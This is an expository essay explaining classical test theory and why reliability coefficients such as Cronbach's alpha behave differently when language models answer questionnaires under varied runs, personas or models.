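# What reliability coefficients mean when a language model answers a questionnaire

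## Reliability in human testing and what changes when a language model answers

Psychologists measure attitudes and personality traits with questionnaires. A questionnaire is reliable if differences in scores come mostly from differences between the people who answer it, rather than from chance variation in the measurement. A reliability coefficient expresses this as a number, usually between 0 and 1. The best known is Cronbach's alpha, which is high when respondents who score high on one item tend to score high on the others. Researchers have recently given the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, hoping that a quick test will reveal how a model behaves in use. Many of them report the same kinds of reliability coefficients that are used for people.

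With models, though, the coefficients can vary widely. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item personality questionnaire, and computed alpha for each model in two ways. In the first, the rows of the data table were 27 combinations of technical settings under which the model filled in the questionnaire. In the second, the rows were 30 personas, short character descriptions that the model had to answer as. Averaged over the 11 models, alpha for the eight Extraversion items was 0.24 with settings as rows and 0.86 with personas as rows. One model, GPT-4o mini, pulls the 0.24 average down (the median is 0.70), but it is also the most instructive case. Its answers hardly changed from one setting to the next, and its alpha there was around zero or below. Leaving it out does not change the persona average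 of 0.86, so its alpha with personas must have been near that, even though the model and the eight items were the same.

Values can go even higher. *The Personality Trap* (2026) reports alphas for whole populations of simulated people, including 1.00 (to two decimals) for GPT-4's answers on Extraversion. Random answers gave 0.03. The definition of a reliability coefficient as a ratio helps explain how one model can land at either end of this range.

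### Observed score, true score and error

Classical test theory, which grew out of work that Charles Spearman published in 1904, splits every observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

$$X = T + E$$

The true score, T, is only the average of the scores that a respondent would get if the same measurement could be repeated endlessly. Revelle and Condon (2014), in *Reliability*, warn that it has nothing to do with truth in any deeper sense, because a bias that pushes every repetition the same way becomes part of the average. For example, if someone always exaggerates their own kindness, their true score includes that exaggeration.

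E is whatever remains on one occasion. It averages zero for each respondent by construction, because it is the deviation from that respondent's own average. For the same reason it has no correlation with T across respondents, so the variances simply add up, and reliability is the share that belongs to T:

$$\text{Var}(X) = \text{Var}(T) + \text{Var}(E), \qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(X)}$$

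All these variances run across respondents. That detail is easy to skip over, and most of the trouble with language models starts there.

A small example shows the ratio at work. Four people take a vocabulary test of ten words, and later a second test of the same difficulty with ten other words. (The setting comes from Briggs, in *A Guide to Reliability*; the numbers here are invented to come out even.)

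| | True score | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Carla | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| David | 8 | 7 | 9 |

The true scores average 6 and each is 2 points away from that average, so their variance is 4. Every error is one point up or down, so the error variance is 1. The scores on either test have variance 5, and the reliability is 4/5, or 0.8.

A real tester never sees the column of true scores but can correlate the two columns of test scores, and that correlation is also 0.8. The errors on the two tests are uncorrelated with each other and with the true scores, so the columns share only T, and their covariance equals Var(T). Dividing this covariance by the variance of the scores gives the reliability. Testers can therefore estimate reliability by repeating the measurement and correlating the results, without observing any true scores.

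The same test can have a different reliability in a different group. If the four true scores were 5, 5, 7 and 7, with the same errors as before, Var(T) would fall to 1 and the reliability to 0.5. If all four people had a true score of 6, the reliability would be zero. In both cases, the test would still score each person within a point of their true score, as before. A reliability coefficient therefore always describes a questionnaire together with a set of respondents. Lee Cronbach, the psychologist after whom alpha is named, was making this point in the 1940s.

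### What the tester repeats

A tester has to choose what to repeat, and that choice determines what counts as error, E. For retest reliability, the tester gives the same items to the same people again after some time. Any shift in their relative standing counts as error, including one caused by a genuine change of mind. For parallel forms, the tester writes a second version of the test with different but matched items, so the peculiarities of individual items also count as error. Internal consistency, the family that includes alpha, needs only one sitting because the items serve as repetitions of one another. Whatever is peculiar to a single item counts as error, but a mood that lasts through the whole sitting counts as part of the true score.

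Cronbach (1947), in *Test "reliability"*, gave these quantities separate names after finding that psychologists were using one word for all of them. The retest correlation is a coefficient of stability. Internal consistency and the correlation between two matched forms taken at the same time are coefficients of equivalence. Two matched forms taken at different times give a coefficient of stability and equivalence, which is usually the lowest because both changes over time and differences between the forms reduce it. Cronbach added a "hypothetical self-correlation", the correlation of a test with itself at a single instant, which nobody can measure in a person.

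None of these estimates any other. Cronbach mentions physiological measurements that agree closely between two halves of one session but poorly between sessions, because the instrument reads the body accurately and the body has changed by the next visit. Whether that makes the measurement unreliable depends on whether one wanted to know the person's state at the time or a lasting characteristic. Revelle and Condon similarly ask of any coefficient, "reliability over what?", and sort the usual ones by whether they generalize over forms, times, items or raters.

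Memory is a further difficulty with human respondents. The theory requires repetitions that do not influence each other, but people recall their earlier answers, get bored, or start thinking about a subject because someone asked about it. Cronbach thought that real retests hardly ever met this requirement, so a retest coefficient could be too high or too low, with no way of telling which. Briggs explains the ideal to students by imagining that the tester "brainwashes" the test-taker after each administration. A tester can do something quite close to this with a language model by starting a new conversation.

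### How a model fills in a questionnaire

The researcher writes a prompt, the text that the model receives. It typically contains the original questionnaire's instructions, the rating scale, an item, and a request to answer with only a number. The model then computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If the prompt works, nearly all the probability falls on the numbers of the scale. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, that some studies analyze these probabilities directly and others score the answer the model gives.

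Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 5 the model gives the answer 4 a probability of 0.6, 5 a probability of 0.3 and 3 a probability of 0.1. Sampling means drawing one answer at random according to these probabilities. Over many draws the answers average 4.2, with a variance of 0.36. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares each one and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The average barely changes, to 4.17, but the variance drops by almost half, to 0.19. At a temperature of zero the model always returns the most likely answer, here 4, so the variance is zero. Ye and colleagues call this greedy decoding and note that it makes results reproducible but hides the other answers the model might have given.

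The seed is the number that starts the random draw. A model should give the same answer again if the seed, prompt and temperature are the same. A new seed gives a new draw from the same probabilities. When a model writes out reasoning before it answers, it samples the reasoning too, so the spread of final ratings depends on all the different reasoning it could write.

The model's statelessness matters most for reliability: answering a question does not change the model. Nothing carries over from one call (a single prompt sent to the model by a program) to the next unless the program includes it in the next prompt. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the application sends the earlier messages along with each new one. In a fresh context, a new conversation that contains one item and no earlier answers, the model has no record of having been given any other item of the questionnaire.

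Researchers differ in how they present the items. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, presented each item on its own so that item order could not matter. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, put whole questionnaires into the prompt, so a model writing its fortieth answer has the previous 39 in its context. This is closer to how a person fills in a questionnaire. Presenting each item in a fresh context has no human counterpart. It is as if a different but identical copy of the respondent answered each item without seeing the rest of the test.

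Answers given in fresh contexts are still related in some respects, because they come from the same model, under the same instructions and on the same scale.

### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

The questionnaire that Jesse Graham and colleagues published in 2011 to measure moral values is a convenient example because researchers have given it to models many times and its subscales are short. It covers five "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), the standard version has 30 scored items, six per foundation, with three of the six in each of its two parts.

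In one part the respondent rates how relevant a consideration is to deciding whether something is right or wrong. For Care the considerations are whether someone suffered emotionally, whether someone looked after a weak or vulnerable person, and whether someone was cruel. In the other part the respondent agrees or disagrees with moral statements, one of which is "It can never be right to kill a human being." A higher answer always means more Care. The answers run from 0 to 5 in the original scoring; coded from 1 to 6, the six of them add up to a score between 6 and 36. (Some studies average the items instead of adding them. This divides true scores and errors by the same number and leaves the reliability alone.)

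In human data for the Norwegian version, the Care subscale had a mean score of 26.7, a standard deviation of 4.2 and an alpha of 0.62. If we take alpha as the reliability, the score variance of about 17.6 splits into 10.9 for true differences between people and 6.7 for error. The typical error is then about 2.6 points, so even among the people the subscale was meant for, someone who scores 27 today could easily score 24 or 30 on an equivalent occasion.

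When a model answers each item in a fresh context, one pass through the Care subscale takes six calls and returns six numbers, whose sum or average is the score for that run. Researchers repeat the questions and summarize the answers in different ways. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), an early application to GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, asked each question 50 times and kept the most frequent answer. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) used a newer version of the questionnaire, with 36 items and six foundations, and repeated it 100 times for each model in each of eight languages. Jung and colleagues averaged five runs with different seeds at each model's default temperature. The choice of summary can change the result slightly, since with the odds in the earlier example, the most frequent answer is 4 and the average is 4.2.

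Averaging answers is enough to produce a score, but a reliability coefficient needs a table with many rows, and researchers have to decide what each row represents. Peereboom and colleagues treated each model as a population and about 400 runs of it, at temperatures spread between 0 and 1, as individual people. One of their three models, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, gave the same answer to some items in every run, which ruled out any analysis of how its items vary together. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) has GPT-4o answer as 100 personas, ten times per item, at a temperature of 0.1. Data like these could form a table of 100 rows, one for each persona, or a table of ten rows, one for each repetition by a single persona, and the two tables might not give similar coefficients.

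Different personas can produce very different scores. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses the same 30 questions, one persona raised the models' scores on authority and purity, while another lowered their scores on most of the foundations. A table of scores from different personas therefore resembles a group of people who differ widely, while a table of runs that differ only in their seed is more like the four people who all had a true score of 6.

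Ye and colleagues find that some studies treat a language model as a population and others treat it as one individual. Jung and colleagues treated each of their 17 models as an individual, so calculating alpha would have required a sample of models. They left alpha out because it is unclear how such a sample should be put together.

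## What a true score is for a model with no memory between questions

Briggs explains repeated measurement to students with the idea of brainwashing a test-taker, which goes back to the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. In 1959 he imagined a Mr. Brown who is unsure what he thinks of the United Nations. A researcher asks whether Mr. Brown is in favor of it, and must then "'wash his brains' and ask him the same question again". Mr. Brown sometimes says yes and sometimes no, and after many rounds the researcher works out the proportion of favorable answers.

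Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick built this story into *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores*, the 1968 textbook that gave classical test theory its standard form. They assign to each person a probability distribution over the scores that the person could get on a given test, and they call it the propensity distribution. A propensity is a tendency to produce certain results, like the tendency of a coin to land heads about half the time. The true score t of person i is the mean, or expected value, of this distribution:

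$$t_i = \mathcal{E}(X_i)$$

If Mr. Brown would say yes in 70 percent of the rounds, and yes counts as 1 and no as 0, his true score is 0.7, even though no single answer scores 0.7.

Borsboom (2003), in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, traces the need for a brainwashing story in Lord and Novick's statistics textbook to astronomy. Astronomers measured a planet's position many times and assumed that accidental disturbances would cancel out, so that the average lay close to the real position. This was an assumption about the world and could have been false. Psychologists could not copy the procedure because people remember, learn and get tired. Lord and Novick instead defined the true score as the average, which makes the errors average zero whatever the world is like. Borsboom calls the resulting theory a tautology whose central quantity is an average over repetitions that nobody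 can carry out. Mr. Brown would need to travel back in time as well as have his brain washed, because his true score belongs to one particular moment.

Louis Guttman had met the same obstacle earlier. According to the history of test theory in *Logic of Test Analysis*, he proved in 1945 that a test's reliability equals the correlation between two independent trials of it in a large population. He doubted that anyone could get independent trials from people, so he derived six lower bounds, which the reliability cannot fall below if errors are independent. One of these later became famous as Cronbach's alpha, which is thus partly a substitute for independent repetition that is impossible with people.

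### Repetition as an ordinary procedure

Repeating a question independently is easy with a language model, because a new conversation holds no trace of the previous answer. The model also stays the same between repetitions, provided that the company running it does not change it.

In the earlier example, a model answered an item with 4, 5 or 3, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These probabilities are the propensity distribution, and its mean, 4.2, is the true score. A researcher can calculate the true score exactly from the probabilities or, if only the answers are available, estimate it by averaging them over many runs. The standard deviation of a single answer is 0.6, and the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so it is 0.06 after 100 runs and 0.006 after 10,000. When a model reasons before it answers, averaging is usually the only way,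 because nobody can list all the reasoning it might produce, but more runs still reduce the typical error.

When a model answers the same fixed prompt repeatedly, only the random draw differs between repetitions. This settles a question that troubles Borsboom about people, which is what is supposed to differ from one repetition to the next. If nothing differs, the randomness has to be inherent in the person, as if he were a quantum particle. If anything may differ, he could turn into somebody else. If only certain things differ, such as a headache or noise from a schoolyard, then "random error" covers whatever the theorist chose to vary.

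A model's true score can also be used to make a testable prediction. If the score is 4.2, the next thousand runs should average about 4.2. Borsboom concludes that a person's true score predicts nothing anyone could observe, because it describes what would happen in an impossible situation.

Researchers have to state the conditions in full, however, including the temperature, because changing it shifts the mean slightly, and how the items are presented. Lazarsfeld's procedure removes memory between repetitions of the same question. A researcher can meet this requirement with the whole questionnaire in one conversation by starting a new conversation for each run, and the true score then belongs to the questionnaire in that order. Asking each item in a new conversation also removes memory between different items, which goes beyond what Lazarsfeld imagined.

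### A new wording has a new true score

The prompt is also one of the fixed conditions. It includes everything the model receives, such as the instructions, scale labels, option order, and punctuation. Jung and colleagues replaced the colon in "Your answer:" with a question mark. Strictly speaking, even this change creates a new propensity distribution with its own mean, though that mean may be very close to the old one.

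Lord and Novick distinguish a respondent's specific true score, which is the average over repetitions of one form of a test, from the generic true score, which is the average over all the forms the tester would accept as interchangeable. Suppose a model's mean answer to "It can never be right to kill a human being" is 4.2, and its means for two paraphrases are 3.6 and 4.5. These are three specific true scores, and if the three wordings were the only acceptable ones, the generic true score would be their average, 4.1. Ten thousand runs with the original wording would estimate the 4.2 to within about a hundredth of a point, but estimating the 4.1 requires running other wordings too.

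The size of the error depends on which of the two scores the researcher wants. A single answer has an error variance of 0.36 as an estimate of the specific true score. If the researcher picks a wording at random and wants the generic score, the differences between wordings count as error too. The three means lie 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 away from 4.1, which adds a variance of 0.14. The total is then 0.50, assuming that the answers to each wording vary equally. Lord (1964) pointed out in *Nominally and Rigorously Parallel Test Forms* that test forms used interchangeably are never quite parallel, however hard their makers try, and that they need a different standard error from the classical one.

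The mathematics does not determine which of the two a researcher should prefer. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, hold that a true score has no single definition, since the investigator decides what counts as a repetition based on what the scores are for. Borsboom regards this freedom as a weakness, because every test has its own true score and the theory has no good way to express that two tests measure the same thing. Two wordings could have equal means by coincidence, just as a person's height in one unit could equal their weight in another. This is a practical difficulty for the generic true score, because somebody has to decide which paraphrases still count as the same question, and cannot do so from the answers alone.

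### A true score need not measure a trait

If a model answers 4 to every question, its true score on the Care subscale, where answers run from 0 to 5, is 24 out of 30, with no random error. Its true scores on the Authority and Purity subscales are also 24. All three scores are well defined, and they reflect the model's habit of answering 4.

Borsboom invents an even odder test for people, with three items: "I would like to be a military leader", a simple sum, and "I am over six feet tall". The tester adds up the answers and multiplies the total by the number of letters in the person's name. Everyone has a true score on this test, and the test would probably be highly reliable, because true scores would differ between people much more than each person's score would vary by chance. Even when a test does measure what it should, the true score can differ from the real value of what is measured.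 Suppose a diagnostic test detects Alzheimer's disease in 80 percent of the patients who have it, and its only mistakes are random. If having the disease is coded as 1, a patient who has it has a real value of 1 but a true score of 0.8.

Lee and Harris therefore reject what test theorists call the platonic reading, which treats the true score as the real amount of whatever the test is meant to measure. Borsboom has since defended classical test theory against some of its critics, but without restoring that reading. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, consider it a strength that the theory applies even if every item measures a different attribute. In their view, a sum of item scores is valuable to the extent that it predicts events and behavior of practical interest. Someone could therefore know a model's Care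 score to three decimals without knowing anything about how the model treats people.

### One model has a standard error but no reliability

The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation of a respondent's scores around their true score, so it can be defined for a single respondent. But a single respondent has only one true score, so Var(T) is zero, and reliability, Var(T)/Var(X), is also zero however precise the test is. If the model also gives the same answers every time, Var(X) is zero too and the ratio is undefined. Novick (1965), in *The Axioms and Principal Results of Classical Test Theory*, excluded this case by assuming that a person's observed score has a positive variance.

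With people, testers have to work backward. Briggs explains that they cannot observe how one person's scores would vary over independent repetitions, so they estimate reliability in a group and derive an average standard error from it:

$$\text{standard error} = \text{SD}(X)\,\sqrt{1-\text{reliability}}$$

The average standard error can hide large differences between individuals. In a simulation by Briggs, one student's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and another's have a standard deviation of 1, so a single figure for the whole class would describe neither student well. A researcher can measure an individual model's standard error directly, and needs a group only to estimate reliability.

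Suppose a model answers all six Care items with the probabilities from the earlier example. Each answer has a variance of 0.36. The answers come from separate random draws, so the variances add to 2.16, and the standard error of the total is the square root of that, 1.47 points. The model's true score is 25.2 out of 30. The table places this model in four comparison groups. Every member of a group has the same standard error. All the numbers are invented except the variance in the third row, which comes from the Norwegian respondents.

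| Comparison group | Variance of true scores | Standard error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of this model | 0 | 1.47 | 0 |
| Chatbots with very similar answers | 1 | 1.47 | 0.32 |
| Models that differ as much as the Norwegian respondents | 10.9 | 1.47 | 0.83 |
| Sharply contrasting personas | 36 | 1.47 | 0.94 |

The model's answers are the same in every row. For a decision about this one model, the useful number is 1.47, and a reliability of 0.94 says no more about its precision than a reliability of 0.32. (The Norwegian respondents had an alpha of only 0.62 with the same variance of true scores. One reason is that alpha treats the peculiarities of single items as error, whereas repeating the same six questions to a model does not.)

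### One individual or many simulated people

To report a reliability coefficient, a researcher therefore has to say who the respondents are. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, say GPT-4 can be viewed either as one individual whose answers to the same prompt vary somewhat, or as a population, described by its probabilities, in which each answer comes from a different member. Their experiments use each view in turn.

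One reason to treat a model as an individual is that people take tests so that others can draw conclusions about them individually, and a company choosing a chatbot wants to know about that chatbot. Another is that a run of random draws doesn't resemble a person. The same person answers the first Care item and the sixth, but when each item has a fresh context and its own draw, the six answers in run 12 are no more connected to one another than to those in run 13. They form a simulated person only in the sense that somebody recorded them on the same line.

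Borsboom takes another version of Lazarsfeld's thought experiment from the psychologist William Rozeboom. The tester makes many copies of one person and tests each copy once, instead of brainwashing the same person many times. The resulting distribution is the same propensity distribution of one individual, and calling the copies a population does not create differences in their true scores.

The population view is much more plausible when the model is given personas. A model learns from the writing of many people, and some researchers think its answers reproduce and blend what those people wrote. A persona description can bring out one consistent way of answering. Because the description is in the prompt for every item, it also links the answers in a row, even when each item has a fresh context. A researcher simulating survey respondents wants to measure the differences between personas.

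Researchers also use personas to get enough variation for analysis. When Sühr and colleagues gave models a 60-item personality questionnaire without personas, the answers varied too little for factor analysis, a method for finding groups of items that vary together. Raising the temperature did not help enough. Adding personas produced enough variation, as did fixing the answer to the first question at one of the five options and letting the model answer the other 59 in the same conversation. Serapio-García and colleagues also used persona descriptions to create a sample.

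Jung and colleagues object that the results may depend on which personas the researcher picks. Sühr and colleagues add that nobody knows how instructions to play a character affect the validity of a personality test, even when people take it. Both objections follow from the definition of a true score. A new persona is a new prompt, so it has its own true score, and the researcher who writes the descriptions largely decides how far apart these scores lie. A high coefficient then means that the questionnaire separates these characters well when this model plays them. It may be very weak evidence about the model when it answers without a persona.

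A researcher can also treat each model as an individual and use different models as the respondents, but this requires that the models differ. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, point out that personality traits describe differences between individuals, and they find limited evidence of such differences between models. Most studies in their review report the same socially desirable profile of high openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, and low neuroticism. Models that all score high on a trait can still differ in how high, but the spread may well be narrow, as in the second row of the table.

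It is also unclear which models belong in the sample, which is why Jung and colleagues left out alpha. Nine of their 17 models are versions of two model families, Gemma and Qwen, mostly in different sizes, so it is hard to say whether they count as nine respondents or two.

Jung and colleagues do not report alpha, but they do correlate test scores across their models with other tests and with behavior. These correlations depend on differences between the models, as a reliability coefficient would, and could also change with a different selection of models. Leaving out alpha avoids a doubtful number, but the paper then does not show how much of the spread between the models is error. Jung and colleagues ran each model five times, so they could have estimated the part of that error that comes from random sampling.

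## Cronbach's alpha when each item is answered on its own

For a scale with k items, the formula for Cronbach's alpha is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \text{Var}(X_i)}{\text{Var}(X_{\text{total}})}\right)$$

where X_i is the answer to item i and X_total is the sum of the answers. All the variances run across the rows of the data table, which for human data are people.

The variance of a sum equals the sum of the separate variances plus the covariances of all the pairs:

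$$\text{Var}(X_{\text{total}}) = \sum_i \text{Var}(X_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \text{Cov}(X_i, X_j)$$

The expression in brackets is therefore the share of the total's variance that comes from covariances between items. If answers to different items are uncorrelated, the covariances are zero and so is alpha. If all the items rise and fall together by the same amount, the expression equals (k−1)/k, and multiplying it by the factor in front gives an alpha of 1.

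Alpha equals reliability only under two assumptions. The first is that the difference between any two respondents' true scores is the same on every item. If Ana's true score on the first Care item is a point above Ben's, it must also be a point above his on the other five, although everyone may score higher on some items than on others. The second is that errors on different items are uncorrelated. Unequal differences make alpha too low, which is why Guttman could derive it as a lower bound. Errors that rise and fall together can make it too high, because the formula counts all covariance between items as true-score covariance.

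### Repeated runs of one model

Suppose a model answers the six Care items 100 times under one fixed prompt, with each item in a fresh context. The table has 100 rows and six columns. Each column holds 100 random draws from the model's probabilities for that item, and no draw influences any other. For two different items, the average of the product of the answers therefore equals the product of the averages:

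$$\text{Cov}(X_i, X_j) = E[X_i X_j] - E[X_i]\,E[X_j] = 0$$

The same is true of all 15 pairs of items, so the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero.

Shuffling each column separately in a table of runs doesn't change the expected covariances, because the model gave each answer in a row independently. In a table of people, the same shuffle would put Ana's first answer next to Ben's second, and the covariances would disappear.

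This result does not depend on the model's opinions. Suppose one model averages 4.2 on all six Care items, and another averages 4.5 on three of them and 0.5 on the other three. The first model's answers seem to show consistent concern about suffering, and the second model's answers contradict each other, but both models have an alpha of zero. The first model's consistency is in its six averages, which are the same in every row and so add no covariance between items.

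A researcher who wants to know whether one model's views fit together can compare its average answers directly. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes work by Nunes and colleagues (2024), who described "moral hypocrisy" in language models, meaning gaps between the models' abstract principles and their concrete judgments. A gap between two average answers can appear in a single model under a single prompt, where alpha would be zero with or without the gap.

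Alpha approaches zero as the number of runs grows, but with a limited number of runs, some covariance arises by chance. With six items, the computed alpha is typically within about 0.16 of zero for 100 runs and within about twice that for 27 runs. A single alpha of 0.3 from a few dozen runs is therefore weak evidence that the items truly covary. At a temperature of zero, the answers don't vary between runs, so alpha and reliability are both undefined.

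### What the items in a row must share

If alpha is clearly above zero even though the model answered every item separately, the covariance must have come from somewhere. The law of total covariance shows where to look. Let R stand for everything that is the same for all the items in a row, such as the model, the persona, the wording of the instructions and the temperature. Then

$$\text{Cov}(X_i, X_j) = E\big[\text{Cov}(X_i, X_j \mid R)\big] + \text{Cov}\big(E[X_i \mid R],\, E[X_j \mid R]\big)$$

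The first term is the covariance that remains among rows with identical conditions. It is zero when items are answered separately, as argued above. The second term is positive if the conditions that raise a model's average answer to one item also raise its average answer to another. A positive alpha therefore requires some condition that is the same for every item in a row but differs between rows. In a table of runs, the model does not meet this requirement because it is the same in every row, and the random draws do not meet it because each item has its own.

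Items may covary because some models value care more than others, because some personas describe kinder people, or because some prompts push every answer toward the high end of the scale. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* randomly varied the labels on the answer scale. If every item in a repetition had received the same labels, any effect of the labels on the answers could have created covariance in an otherwise ordinary table of runs.

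Reusing a seed can have a similar effect. If a program uses the same seed for all six calls in a run, the calls may draw the same random numbers, and the answers can then rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to their content. Giving each call its own seed prevents this.

Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026), in *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, tested directly whether separate calls are independent. Their method for combining several language models that classify texts assumes that the models' answers to the same text are independent. They had eight classifiers judge 20 texts from a safety dataset, 100 times each. With the text held fixed, the correlations between pairs of classifiers, averaged over texts, were between −0.10 and 0.15. When the researchers pooled the texts, the correlations reached 0.69, because most of the classifiers gave one verdict on some texts and the opposite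 verdict on others.

They also compared the joint dependence among all eight classifiers with what remained after shuffling each classifier's answers. At the 5 percent level, this test rejected independence for one of the 20 texts, which is the number expected by chance. The result fits the two terms of the equation well, with the text in the role of R. It is only partly comparable to a questionnaire, though, because different classifiers judged the same text, whereas in a questionnaire the same model answers different items. Two calls to the same model could be linked in ways that calls to different models are not, for instance through a shared seed. A researcher can check for such links in any questionnaire by computing alpha over many runs of one model and seeing whether it is near zero.

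### The Care subscale in four designs

Alpha takes a simple form if the rows differ by the same amount on every item. Call the variance of these shared differences v, and the variance of an answer around its own average s. Each item then has variance v + s, each pair of items has covariance v, and the formula reduces to

$$\alpha = \frac{kv}{kv + s}$$

The table applies this to the six Care items, using invented variances. A single answer always has a sampling variance of 0.5, and averaging over 30 runs divides that by 30.

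| What each row is | Shared variance v | Remaining variance s | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of the same model | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One run of a different model | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| A different model, averaged over 30 runs | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.947 |
| One run of a different persona | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.857 |

The third row covers the same models as the second, and they still differ very little, with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Alpha rises from 0.375 to 0.947 only because averaging 30 runs removes most of the random variation. Somebody who gives the questionnaire to each model once cannot rely on the higher value.

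The Norwegian respondents' alpha of 0.62 and score variance of about 17.6 imply a shared variance of roughly 0.30 and a remaining variance of 1.12 per item. The imaginary personas differ from one another somewhat more than these people do, but their higher alpha is due more to their remaining variance, which is less than half as large.

Real models do not differ equally on all items. One might object strongly to killing but give little weight to emotional suffering, while another does the reverse. Such differences are stable, so they would return in every run, but they add no covariance between items. If u is their variance, alpha becomes

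$$\alpha = \frac{kv}{kv + u + s}$$

Raising u from 0 to 0.1 lowers the alpha for single runs of different models from 0.375 to 0.33. Averaging over 30 runs then gives an alpha of 0.72 instead of 0.947, and no number of runs can bring it above 0.75, because these stable peculiarities count as error in alpha.

### What the rows were in published studies

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models a 300-item personality questionnaire. The models answered each item separately, and the researchers took the most probable option as the answer. With no random sampling, repeating a prompt would have produced the same answers every time. The variation came from the prompts, which combined 50 short biographies, with lines such as "I like to remodel homes", with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer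 options. This gave 1,250 rows per model. According to the paper, the biographies served partly to "create necessary variation in responses across prompts".

For Flan-PaLM 62B, a Google model trained to follow instructions, the reliability coefficients averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. For PaLM 62B, which had not received that training, alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. A negative alpha means that, after scoring, the answers to items about the same trait tended to move in opposite directions. Both models answered the same items with the same 1,250 prompts, so varied prompts alone do not guarantee a high alpha. The model's scored answers to items about the same trait also have to rise and fall together from prompt to prompt.

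The questionnaire's length also raises alpha. It has about 60 items per trait, and with 60 items a shared variance of 0.05 gives an alpha of 0.857 when s is 0.5. The six-item Care subscale needed ten times as much shared variance to reach the same value.

The 1,250 rows contain only 50 characters, each with 25 combinations of wording. All the items in a row share both the biography and the wording, so either could have produced the covariance. One biography may make the model answer as an outgoing person, and one way of presenting the options may draw more outgoing answers from every character. Alpha combines the two effects, but researchers could separate them by comparing rows that have the same biography and different wordings. The peer-reviewed version of the study, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, limits its conclusion to some models "under specific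 prompting configurations". The algebra supports that limit, because a different set of biographies and wordings could give a different alpha.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, used different models as rows. The questionnaire covers behavior typical of chatbots, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times in fresh contexts, and Contreras computed alpha from each model's averages. This is the design in the third row of the table, but with longer scales of 10 to 29 items. The five scales had alphas between 0.930 and 0.974.

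The way Contreras chose the items also favors a high alpha. Contreras kept the 100 of 240 statements that factor analysis grouped most clearly, so they already varied together across these 25 models. Alpha stayed almost the same when Contreras recomputed it from runs not used in the selection. But those runs came from the same models, whose averages hardly changed, so they do not independently test whether the items would vary together in other models. Refitting the analysis without each developer's models in turn comes closer to such a test, and at least 90 percent of the items stayed in their original groups.

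These alphas also apply to only one type of question. Contreras wrote a second set of items that described situations and offered four possible responses. The two sets covered the same kinds of behavior, but their rankings of the models were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. A scale can therefore have an alpha above 0.93 and still rank models differently from other questions on the same subject. This comparison does not show whether either set predicts what the models do.

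Models differed much less in another large comparison. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families, and differences between models accounted for 3 percent of the total variance in scores. In the second row of the table, such differences account for 9 percent of the variance of a single answer, and alpha is just 0.375. If the share were 3 percent for each Care item and the rest were random variation, alpha would be 0.16 for single runs and 0.85 for averages over 30 runs. Averaging would help less if much of the remaining 97 percent consisted of stable peculiarities.

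A 3 percent share is compatible with the high alphas that Contreras reports. Contreras wrote items about behavior that varies between chatbots, kept the ones that worked best and averaged away most of the random variation, whereas the Big Five questionnaires were designed to distinguish people. In the answers of the 244 models, four of the five traits also had correlations of 0.92 or more with each other, so a scale that mixed items from those four would probably have nearly as high an alpha as a scale for any one of them. A high alpha for Extraversion would therefore not show that the models differed in extraversion specifically.

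### Alpha as a measure of playing a character

High values of alpha for personas measure something about the model, even though the researcher supplies the differences that produce them. For example, when a model answers each item as a youth pastor in a separate context, only the persona description links the six Care answers. If all six are higher for the pastor than for a ruthless businessman, the model has turned each short description into a consistent pattern of answers.

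This test is harder than the one a human actor faces, because the actor can remember earlier answers and match them. PaLM 62B, for example, does not pass it. The test is relevant to a company that offers chatbots with different personalities or a researcher who wants to simulate many different survey respondents.

Serapio-García and colleagues found further evidence for this view when they gave the models a second Big Five questionnaire under the same 1,250 prompts. For Flan-PaLM 540B, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.90, and correlations between different traits were 0.51 lower on average. For PaLM 62B, the average correlation for the same trait was only 0.05. The larger model's consistency thus extended to new items and was partly specific to each trait. Some of the agreement could still come from the wording of the prompts, since both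 questionnaires used the same ones.

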